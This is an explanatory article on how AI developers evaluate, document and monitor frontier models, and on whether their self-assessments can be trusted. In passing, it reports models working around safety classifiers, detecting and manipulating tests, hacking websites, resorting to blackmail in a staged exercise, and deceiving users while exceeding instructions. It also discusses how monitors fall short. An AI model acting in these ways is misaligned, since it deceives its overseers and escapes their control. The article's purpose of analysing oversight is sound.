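# Judging AI developers' safety practices: uplift studies, system cards and monitoring of deployed models

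## What developers test, publish and monitor

AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable models, test new models for dangerous abilities, publish some of the results and monitor how people use the models after release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three main areas of concern: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced attacks on computer systems; and models that act or do AI research on their own. Developers write many of the rules for this work themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. One example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI counted eleven other companies with similar policies. OpenAI (2026), which makes ChatGPT,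 has its Preparedness Framework and a separate document for what the law now requires.

### One model, from training to the months after release

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is a convenient example because its *System Card* (2026) covers most of the steps.

Testing starts before training ends. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model at various points during training and tests several of them, then bases its final judgement on the version it means to release and on the trend leading up to it. Some snapshots are "helpful-only", meaning they lack the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Testers can't learn from a refusal whether the model could have done the task, so for several weapons-related tests Anthropic reports scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot instead of from the finished model. A model looks safer than it is when testers fail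 to get its best performance. Trying to get that performance through prompting, tools, training or practice is called elicitation, and using helpful-only snapshots is one part of it.

The tests include automated question sets, trials with human participants, and red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic runs most tests in-house and brings in outside testers for some. If a model does not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, the company may skip expensive tests, including human trials, because it considers the results unlikely to change its assessment.

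The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt under a safety framework. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind. Neither definition includes a test score, so somebody has to judge whether a model meets it. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 fell short of the higher threshold. It could not be fully confident whether the model had reached the lower one, and treated it as having done so.

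OpenAI uses the same device. It placed its GPT-6 Astra model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, this means that the model, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them in a wide range of well-defended targets, without human direction. OpenAI responded with stronger protections. Developers sometimes halt work as well. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework.

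A developer's judgment about whether a model has reached the threshold affects which safeguards it chooses. The main safeguard against weapons misuse is the safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks or flags dangerous content. Anthropic also vets users who want an exemption, rewards people who report jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards), and protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifier.

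Anthropic released the same weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. A claim about what "the model" will do means little unless the reader knows which version the tester used.

Developers publish a system card when they release a model, reporting its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. The card for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Companies use the term differently. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a newsletter article, notes that one company's card may describe a whole product built from several models and filters, while another's may describe a family of models and the decision to release them. Cards can also change after release. OpenAI (2026) has added dated notes to the GPT-6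 Astra card on updated alignment tests and on a new product that runs on the model. Users may not all get access to a model's full abilities on the same day. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first.

After release, the developer monitors how the model is used. Classifiers act during a conversation. Offline monitoring is the later review of stored conversations or logs from agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, with tools). It can be slower and more thorough because no user is waiting for a reply, and Anthropic (2026) gives this as its reason for planning to have both. Anthropic also takes reports of jailbreaks and other safety problems from users and security researchers, according to its summary of voluntary commitments.

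The last document in the sequence is the risk report, in which a developer makes its case for how much risk all its models pose, including unreleased ones. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. Anthropic published the last one before Fable 5.1 in August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July, so the next is due between November 2026 and February 2027. Until then, readers have only the system card's account of how the new model changes the August conclusions. A system card covers one release, while Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February considers models, safeguards and security together, judges the company's activities as a whole, and argues that the benefits justify the risk.

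### From what a model can do to the risk that remains

"Safe to release" is the conclusion of an argument with several steps, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one step for evidence of the whole. Where the worry is misuse by people, the argument has roughly the shape of a product:

remaining risk ≈ N × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − s) × H

N is the number of people who would attempt the harm in a year. Each has a chance p₀ of succeeding without the model and p₁ with its help. The safeguards withhold that help in a share s of attempts, and H is the harm that one success causes. The product is a simplification, because blocked attackers try again and some will move to another company's model. Developers can also make the argument without filling in the numbers. Anthropic, for example, states its conclusions in words, such as "very low but not negligible". Still, the product helps to show which term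 each piece of evidence bears on.

| Step | What bears on it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Automated tests, red teaming | System card |
| How much does that help a person? | Trials with human participants, expert ratings | System card, or a separate study |
| How likely is harm then? | Analysis of who would try, and with what means | Risk report |
| How much do the safeguards remove? | Attempts to break them, error rates of classifiers | System card and risk report |
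| What risk remains? | A judgement over all of the above | Risk report |

Test scores don't measure p₀ and are only loosely related to p₁. A model may answer hard virology questions but still fail to help a beginner do the lab work. Risk depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. To measure uplift, researchers give the model to some participants and compare them with a control group that works without it, usually with internet search only. Expert ratings are a cheaper substitute. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists score the model's help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights on the level of a world-leading expert). Such ratings need no control group, so the experts have to guess p₀.

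The meaning of "uplift" also varies between documents. In its September 2026 report on people who misuse its models, Anthropic (2026) uses the word for how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have without it. Such harm comes much later in the chain of events than performance on a task.

Developers estimate N by threat modelling, because no test of a model measures it. They work out, usually with outside specialists, who might try to cause harm, with what resources and by what route. They write up their conclusions in prose, with varying confidence. In its February risk report, Anthropic described the danger of new chemical and biological weapons as "an inherently uncertain threat model".

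For a classifier, s depends mainly on recall, the share of truly harmful cases that a monitor flags. A developer can raise recall by flagging more of everything, but this also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases flagged by mistake. That rate does not enter the product, but a higher one blocks more of the ordinary work of biologists and security engineers. Anthropic accepted some of this blocking in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, where it chose a wider safety margin while it worked on the classifiers.

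A small error in s can cause a large error in the estimated risk. Suppose a new model adds ten times as much to an attacker's chances as the old one did, and the developer believes that its safeguards stop nine in ten attempts. If that is correct, the remaining risk equals the risk the old model posed without safeguards. If the safeguards stop only eight in ten, the remaining risk is twice as high.

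Developers do not always go through every step. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage procedure in which developers first assess the model's abilities and then, if it crosses a threshold, add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Below the threshold, the case for safety rests on the claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability, so it depends on testing that brings out the model's full abilities. If a test underrates the model, the developer also skips the second stage, which might have made up for the mistake. Above the threshold, the case depends mainly on the safeguards. Anthropic uses both arguments for the same model. It assumes the model can help with known weapons and relies on safeguards there, but argues that the model is not capable enough to help with new ones, though it still restricted access to some advanced biology.

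The size of the remaining risk also depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic distinguishes "marginal" risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from "absolute" risk, which the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company can legitimately report either, but its marginal risk can be small even if the industry as a whole is very dangerous, so readers need to know which one a word like "low" refers to.

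### Harm by the model itself, and models that stay inside

The product above assumes a person who means harm. Developers also worry about misalignment, in which the model itself pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend. Of these cases, Anthropic discusses sabotage at greatest length. In sabotage, a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. It might do so in pursuit of a goal or by mistake.

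A model that carries out sabotage itself needs no human accomplice, so uplift is not relevant to this risk. The risk depends on whether the model has the skill, whether it has any tendency to use it for sabotage, what its users give it access to, and whether anyone would notice. The evidence comes from alignment assessments, which test how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to misbehave, and from monitoring its everyday work. The assessments can be misleading because the model may realise it is being tested. Anthropic declines to give guarantees about misalignment partly because models may increasingly have "the ability to detect and manipulate testing". After a set of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe.

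A misaligned model can cause harm before its public release. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report, internally before releasing it, and notes that it did the same with its other frontier models. Employees use these models to write code and generate data, which gives a misaligned model more opportunity to cause damage than it would have in a chat window.

But developers publish system cards when they release a model. For a model kept internal, the public has to wait for a risk report or a separate notice, and Anthropic must publish one of these only if it decides that the model could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, well beyond those it has already analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish. The August 2026 report revealed an internal model, "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger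 "Model 2"* (2026), it appeared to be more powerful than the best Mythos model of the time, and the company had no plan to release it.

### What only the developer can see

Most of the evidence at every step comes from the company whose product is at stake. Outsiders can buy access to the released model and try to break its safeguards, but they usually cannot run the helpful-only version, so they cannot directly measure what the model can do without those safeguards. Without the logs, they cannot tell how much misuse the monitors caught, let alone how much they missed. They also do not know which tests the developer ran but did not report. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* asks developers at least to say whether they are withholding a finding or never ran the test, because readers of a public document cannot otherwise tell which happened.

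Some of the secrecy is justified, because a full account of a weapons test could help someone who wants to cause harm. Anthropic allows itself to redact material for public safety, legal reasons and privacy, and also to protect its intellectual property. It promises to say when it has redacted something. For example, the table of contents of the February risk report lists an appendix titled only "Appendix redacted".

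The developer also sets the thresholds and judges the results. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. In May 2026 the company revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which it said was meant to track the threat better. That may well be right, but outsiders have little to check it against. A finding of unacceptable risk can also make a company lose a product or delay it by some months. Anthropic concedes in the policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

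Any given verdict may still be right. Developers do publish findings that reflect badly on them. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers in rare cases during internal use, and in August it had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". But readers cannot tell whether developers have published all their unfavourable findings. Critics use the term "safety-washing" for presenting work as safety work when it does little to reduce risk. From outside, the documents of a company that does this can look much the same as those of a careful one.

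An outside reviewer, who examines a developer's models, evidence or claims without working for it, can narrow the gap, though usually with the developer's help. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on unpublished material that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, had the power to request an outside review for the August report. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power.

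## Four views of developers' safety work

Close readers of developers' safety documents disagree about their value. Some regard published self-assessment as real safety work, while others think much of it is for show. A third group thinks the claims may be true but that nobody outside the companies can yet know, and a fourth thinks developers exaggerate the danger or look for it in the wrong place. These views partly concern different questions, so one person can hold two of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, for example, praises Anthropic's risk reports but accuses the company of breaking its promises. Anthropic defends its self-assessments and is also asking for a law that would require outside checks of them.

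### Self-assessment as real work

Developers argue first that a published safety policy changes how the company itself works. Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments that tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds. In February 2026, it argued that the policy had worked as a "forcing function". Reliable classifiers need work from many teams with other priorities, and a published requirement gives them all the same reason to do it. Anthropic credits the policy with its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, which were part of the stricter safeguards it switched on in May 2025. It also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents.

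This is Anthropic's own account, and nobody can test what would have happened in those years without the policy. But Anthropic also lists failures in the same account. It had hoped that thresholds would create agreement about when models had become dangerous, but the thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

Developers next argue that having to publish their reasoning makes them gather evidence from different departments, which may reveal gaps. Anthropic found this useful for its own understanding when it wrote a forerunner of the risk reports in 2025. Staff who want to loosen a safeguard also know they will have to explain the change in the next report.

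Companies may also assess themselves more honestly when less depends on the result. GovAI explains that under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to take very burdensome measures or even pause if it declared that a model had reached a high threshold, so it had a reason not to do so. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, removed that consequence. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks it helps that a risk report can't block anything, because the people writing it are freer to say what they believe.

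Mowshowitz did not expect much from this arrangement. In April 2026, in the second of two articles titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he objected that Anthropic was promising to make a strong argument for safety and would itself decide what counted as strong. He argued that a company that needs "a self-convincing safety case" badly enough can always produce one. By August he had changed his mind about the reports: "At first I was skeptical. It turns out I was wrong." He was persuaded by how much unflattering material Anthropic disclosed without having to. The company revealed, for example, that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that it had let unmonitored agents work with access to sensitive resources. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, highlights Anthropic's disclosure that it had overlooked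 a gap in its classifiers for eleven months and, after finding it, had raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

The report did not convince him that the risk was low. He had expected stronger arguments, so his confidence fell slightly, and he was inclined to call the risk from misalignment "medium". Publishing the report was useful in this respect, because it let a critical reader find the weak steps. His praise also depended on a condition that no reader can check: "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

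If self-assessment is real work, reports should keep including findings that the company would rather not publish, and risk ratings should sometimes go up. Both happened in August. A developer should also usually find its own faults before something else exposes them, but the evidence for this is weaker. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had run tests in which models had unintended internet access and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This view would be damaged far more if staff had known of a grave fault while writing a report and left it out.

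### Self-assessment as performance

The word "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which Jay Westerveld coined with hotel notices in mind that ask guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. He concluded that the hotels' real aim was often profit, since they saved on laundry. An AI company can mislead people about safety in a similar way, for example by picking whichever kind of safety research is convenient, calling a model "safe" when the company means "inoffensive", or publicising a safety team that has little power.

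Some of these practices are better than nothing. The harm comes from the false impression they give. People take jobs at the company or invest in it because they think it is careful, and the public worries less than it should. A company that already gets credit for safety also has less reason to do the expensive work.

The word suggests deceit, which is hard to prove from outside, but the main current argument doesn't depend on it. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them, makes this argument in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026). She argues that companies write their own rules, judge their own performance and lose ground to competitors if they slow down, so the rules won't hold when they become burdensome. She does not accuse the people involved of negligence. Her best evidence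 comes from Karnofsky, who felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under Anthropic's old policy, although he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

Gallagher also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They expected that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that hurt returns. If they are right, a company's sincerity makes little difference, because even a sincere company needs the same funding.

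In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz collected the reactions in the first of his April articles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account. Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, and he thinks these assurances won them acceptance from people who would otherwise have objected to their work.

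Other critics object to the content of the policies, whether or not companies follow them. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) concludes that OpenAI could follow its framework without reducing any risk. It also finds that the framework's treatment of competition leans towards greater tolerance of dangerous abilities. It therefore argues that the public cannot rely on developers in general to regulate themselves.

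*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) raises an objection that would hold even if every figure in a system card were correct. Society has to decide which risks it will tolerate, but the developer, whose own conduct is in question, makes that decision for everyone else by choosing which kinds of risk to consider, setting the thresholds and judging the results. For example, Anthropic's risk reports do not treat cyberattacks as one of the core threats. Mowshowitz understands the reasoning, that such attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but finds the omission odd. Whoever is right, Anthropic made that choice itself. *The Conscience Fallacy* accepts that safeguards on models are necessary, but asks that people call them security measures and that incident reports cover who made the decisions as well as what the model did.

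If this view is right, developers will loosen their rules shortly before the rules would require a sacrifice, and will settle disputes over wording in favour of release. Gallagher lists cases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that she thinks fit this pattern. The view would be hard to defend if a developer gave up a great deal to keep its own rule while its rivals carried on. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. OpenAI's pause of its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026 is some evidence against the view, though its strength depends on how long the pause lasted and what OpenAI gave up.

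The charge that safety work is a performance can also become impossible to refute, because a determined critic can treat a candid report as a better performance. The charge is useful only if the critic says in advance what a sincere company would do differently.

### Possibly true, but not established

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers have no good way to tell whether a developer is careful and candid, even when it is. Public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or show that its result carries over to real use. Publishing more would help only partly, because some details should stay confidential and others mean little to non-experts. In finance, independent auditors examine private records and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. Brundage and colleagues want the same for AI companies, and they want auditors to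 examine the whole organisation, since a company can test each model well and still make bad decisions.

METR's reviews show what an outsider with access can add. In March 2026 it examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented", though more analysis would have helped in some places. In May it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, where Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". That verdict comes from an updated review, which already allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

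METR objected to the support for the conclusion, and a badly supported conclusion may still be true. People who hold the third view think most public argument about AI safety misses this distinction, because defenders take "not established" as an accusation of lying and critics take it as proof of danger.

An outside assessor can also vouch that a document's redactions hide nothing important. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had no further redacted information that was important to the report's conclusions. Readers have only the developer's word when a developer gives the same assurance about its own redactions.

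Anthropic now accepts much of this. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, states that "Self-assessment is not enough". It would require large developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would see unredacted reports and publish a review. It also sets a useful standard for risk reports, that readers of the public version should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all of the developer's information. Only a reviewer who has seen both the public version and that information can tell whether a report meets the standard.

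Gallagher supports independent checks but thinks they will achieve little if the rules are weak. Before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate and thinner document to comply with it. She argues that an auditor would probably find that the company had followed this document, because it was easy to follow. Brundage and colleagues agree that audits need meaningful standards. They and Gallagher disagree mostly about what to fix first.

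If the third view is right, reviewers with confidential access should fairly often learn things that change their verdict, in either direction. If years of reviews only confirmed the public documents, readers could have trusted those documents all along, and outside review would seem unnecessary. A disaster at a company that reviewers had just approved would also count against this view, because it would suggest that even deep access is not enough.

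This position is also little use to someone who has to act now. A government deciding whether to allow a release can't wait for a profession of AI auditors to develop, and a finding of "not established" doesn't help it decide what to do in the meantime.

### Danger exaggerated or misplaced

These three views assume that developers are worried about roughly the right things. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) concluded that public evidence did not support the attention that companies and governments were giving to AI and biological weapons.

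Their first complaint was about missing comparisons. One early study suggested that chatbots would make dangerous knowledge widely accessible, but it had no control group that used only the internet. None of the later studies that included such a group reported a statistically significant gain from using the model.

Their second complaint was that getting information is only an early step toward causing harm. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skills, many of which people learn by working in a laboratory. Peppin and colleagues found no empirical study linking better access to information with success at the later steps. Researchers had measured one component of p₁ in the previous section's product, and others had treated it as all of p₁. Peppin and colleagues also noticed that AI safety researchers and the much older field of biological risk management rarely cite each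 other's work.

They recommended that researchers study the whole chain of steps, that policymakers pay more attention to models built specially for biology, and that nobody mandate tests without a sound account of how the tested ability leads to harm. They called biological harm from AI a future risk and wrote that dismissing it "would be irresponsible". Four of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere or Mistral AI, which develop models and might have to pay to comply with stricter rules, so there are commercial interests on both sides.

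Models have changed a great deal since 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that one recent model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It also says that what this means for risk in practice is substantially uncertain, because material barriers remain and uplift studies are hard to do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, describes limited evidence that general-purpose models add much to what people can already find on the internet, and mixed results from laboratory work. It also cites an analysis arguing that people overstate the importance of hands-on skill.

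So the 2024 results are a poor guide to current models' knowledge. The argument about the later steps has held up better, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that public, systematic attempts to test it have been rare.

Three of Peppin's co-authors, Stephen Casper, Anka Reuel and Rishi Bommasani, later co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing*, which lists misuse by malicious people among the risks that auditors should examine. This does not necessarily mean they changed their minds. Co-authors did not have to endorse every claim in the paper, and people who find the evidence poor have good reason to want better evidence.

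A related suspicion is that developers design some tests to impress. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team on the company's "blackmail exercise", a staged scenario in which models resorted to blackmail. The team member told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". That purpose doesn't make the results false, but it gives readers reason to ask how many scenarios the testers tried and how ordinary the successful ones were.

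Other critics think that developers worry about the wrong dangers. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that they overlook addiction to AI and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to a machine. Developers have paid attention to hate speech and factual errors from early on, so their idea of safety was never limited to catastrophe. Still, the four risks in Anthropic's proposals to governments are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Brundage and colleagues list a wider range of risks, including addiction and the encouragement of self-harm.

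People who think the danger is exaggerated should expect trials to keep finding that models help only slightly more than the internet does, even as the models' test scores rise. A well-run trial in which beginners with a model completed the practical work far more often than the control group would be strong evidence against their view. So would a real attack in which investigators found that a model gave the attacker help that was unavailable elsewhere. Neither result would answer the complaint about addiction and deskilling, because developers could be right about pathogens and still neglect the effects on their ordinary users.

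### Where the views part

Most of the argument comes down to five disputed points.

1. Do commitments bind? Anthropic now describes its goals for reducing risk as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and expects publicity to keep up the pressure. Gallagher expects companies to bend their rules towards release. Mowshowitz expects them to bend both ways. If a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he thinks the developer will change the threshold or find a way round it. If a model stays below the threshold but is obviously dangerous, he thinks the developer will act as though it had crossed. In that case a reader learns more from studying the people in charge than from studying the policy.

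2. What do uplift measurements show? Sceptics take the lack of a clear gain as a sign that the danger is small. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials could give better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The two sides disagree about who should bear the burden of proof in the meantime.

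3. Can readers check the documents? Mowshowitz found weak arguments in a risk report just by reading it, so published reasoning is open to some checking. Facts are harder to check from outside. Critics of self-written rules would add that a document can be accurate throughout and still cover only the risks that its author chose.

4. Does monitoring work? Anthropic can point to classifiers that it built and improved. It also took eleven months to notice a gap in them. When the company argued that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour by its models, Mowshowitz brought up the unnoticed internet access and asked: "So, are you sure you would notice?" A count of the cases that a monitor caught does not answer him, since nobody knows how many it missed.

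5. Are the reviewers independent? Brundage and colleagues report that developers can strongly influence when a review takes place, what it covers and whether it appears. Anthropic itself warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient reviewer, and suggests that governments rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Under Anthropic's own policy, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power since April 2026 to approve the company's choice of reviewers. But the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance, and Mowshowitz puts little stock in it. A reviewer that depends on a company for access may also hesitate to publish a harsh verdict if it hopes to be invited back. METR's verdict in May is some evidence that a reviewer can publish one anyway.

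## How to tell substance from performance

Readers outside a company can ask six questions about any safety claim it makes. The questions are better for judging single claims than whole companies, because a company often does well on one claim and badly on another.

| Question | A weak answer |
|---|---|
| Does the claim name a result that would change a decision? | The company tests for the danger but doesn't say what it would do about a bad result. |
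| Has it ever cost the developer anything? | The company has never delayed, restricted or dropped a product because of it. |
| Can an outsider check it? | The only evidence is the company's word. |
| Does it measure safety, or only general ability? | The score goes up with every stronger model, whatever the safety team does. |
| Does it cover every place where the model runs? | The safeguard protects the public chatbot but not the agents inside the company. |
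| Does the developer correct errors in public? | A rule or a figure changes without notice. |

### Results that would change a decision

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) makes a claim that does well on the first question. OpenAI monitors its strongest models while it trains and tests them. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies a trigger, a deadline and an action, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Outsiders still can't see how often the alarm goes off or whether the teams pause when it does.

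xAI is at the other end. It has published thresholds, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly set of grades from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, found no procedure that connects crossing one with a decision about release. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons fall somewhere between. They have consequences, but a reader can't tell in advance which result would trigger them.

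### Thresholds that move

A threshold is also a weaker safeguard if the developer can redefine it as its models approach it. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" develop them. Since May 2026, it has required that the AI be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise.

There is a good case that Anthropic changed the policy because it had learned something. Almost any strong model now helps scientists significantly by finding papers, writing analysis code and spotting mistakes, so a threshold based on such help no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. A well-funded team can hire competent people for routine work, but it can't easily hire the few specialists who know the hardest parts. A model that replaces those specialists therefore increases the danger much more than one that saves the team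 some time. Anthropic also made the edit openly, publishing a redline (a copy of the policy with the changes marked).

The argument that the change was a retreat rests on its direction and timing. The new bar is higher, because a model can help a great deal without replacing anyone. Anthropic raised the bar when its models were already passing most of the quick biology tests, and in September it judged that Fable 5.1 did not reach it. Anthropic also issued four versions of its policy between late February and late May.

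Both accounts fit the change in wording. Anthropic could largely settle the matter by judging its next few models under both definitions and publishing both verdicts, as statistical offices do for a while when they change an inflation measure. If a model is below both thresholds, the change made no practical difference for that model. If it crosses only the old one, readers can see which danger Anthropic has decided to tolerate and debate that decision. Without the verdict under the old definition, "below the threshold" in September is less reassuring than it would have been in April.

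Promises to pause are easier to judge. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

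Anthropic may be right that it can't make such commitments alone, but a conditional promise is much harder to hold a developer to, because the decision no longer follows from the developer's own test results. Such a promise also lets each company justify loosening its rules by citing another's behaviour, which one reviewer saw as a problem with all the developers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that this voluntary system is weakening before governments have created a durable replacement.

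### What a costly decision proves

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA reported that the company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, and that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked it to do without checking back with them (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

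A decision to shelve a model is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that an insincere company would be less likely to make it. Suppose a company that cares about safety would shelve the model in eight cases out of ten, and a company that cares only about profit would do so in four. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put the odds at two to one that the company cares about safety. If the profit-minded company would have shelved the model in seven cases out of ten, the odds should stay close to even.

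A company that only wanted to look careful would have had little reason to announce that it was scrapping Astra 6.1 when OpenAI did. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news came just before OpenAI's developer conference, that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The decision also matched OpenAI's August announcement that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

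A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a safety risk. Businesses pay for agents that follow instructions. OpenAI had also just had a series of incidents in which its agents targeted outside organisations, and another would have been expensive. Commercial interest and safety therefore partly aligned. A harder test would be a model that customers love and that endangers only third parties.

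The delay was also shorter than the word "scrapped" suggests. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions, and it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so the gap was two and a half to seven weeks, depending on the planned date.

OpenAI's earlier slowdown involved a similar mix of sacrifices. It put its largest planned run on hold and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It also estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The monitoring may be better evidence than the more dramatic pauses, because OpenAI has to commit that computing power every day and gets no headlines for it.

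Together, these decisions count against the view that OpenAI's safety tests are only for show, because the tests produced unwelcome results and the company acted on them. They don't establish what OpenAI would do if acting on the results meant a year's delay instead of a few weeks. Jackson credits the company but still finds it "incredibly worrying" that a private company made the decision, because a competitor with the same test results might release its model anyway.

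### Promises that outsiders can check

In 2023 and 2024 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 16 AI companies, on matters such as testing, security and research into risks to society. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out whether the companies had kept them.

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, which made 480 scores. They then searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They blame much of the disagreement on the vagueness of the commitments, which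 don't specify exactly what "advancing privacy" requires, for example.

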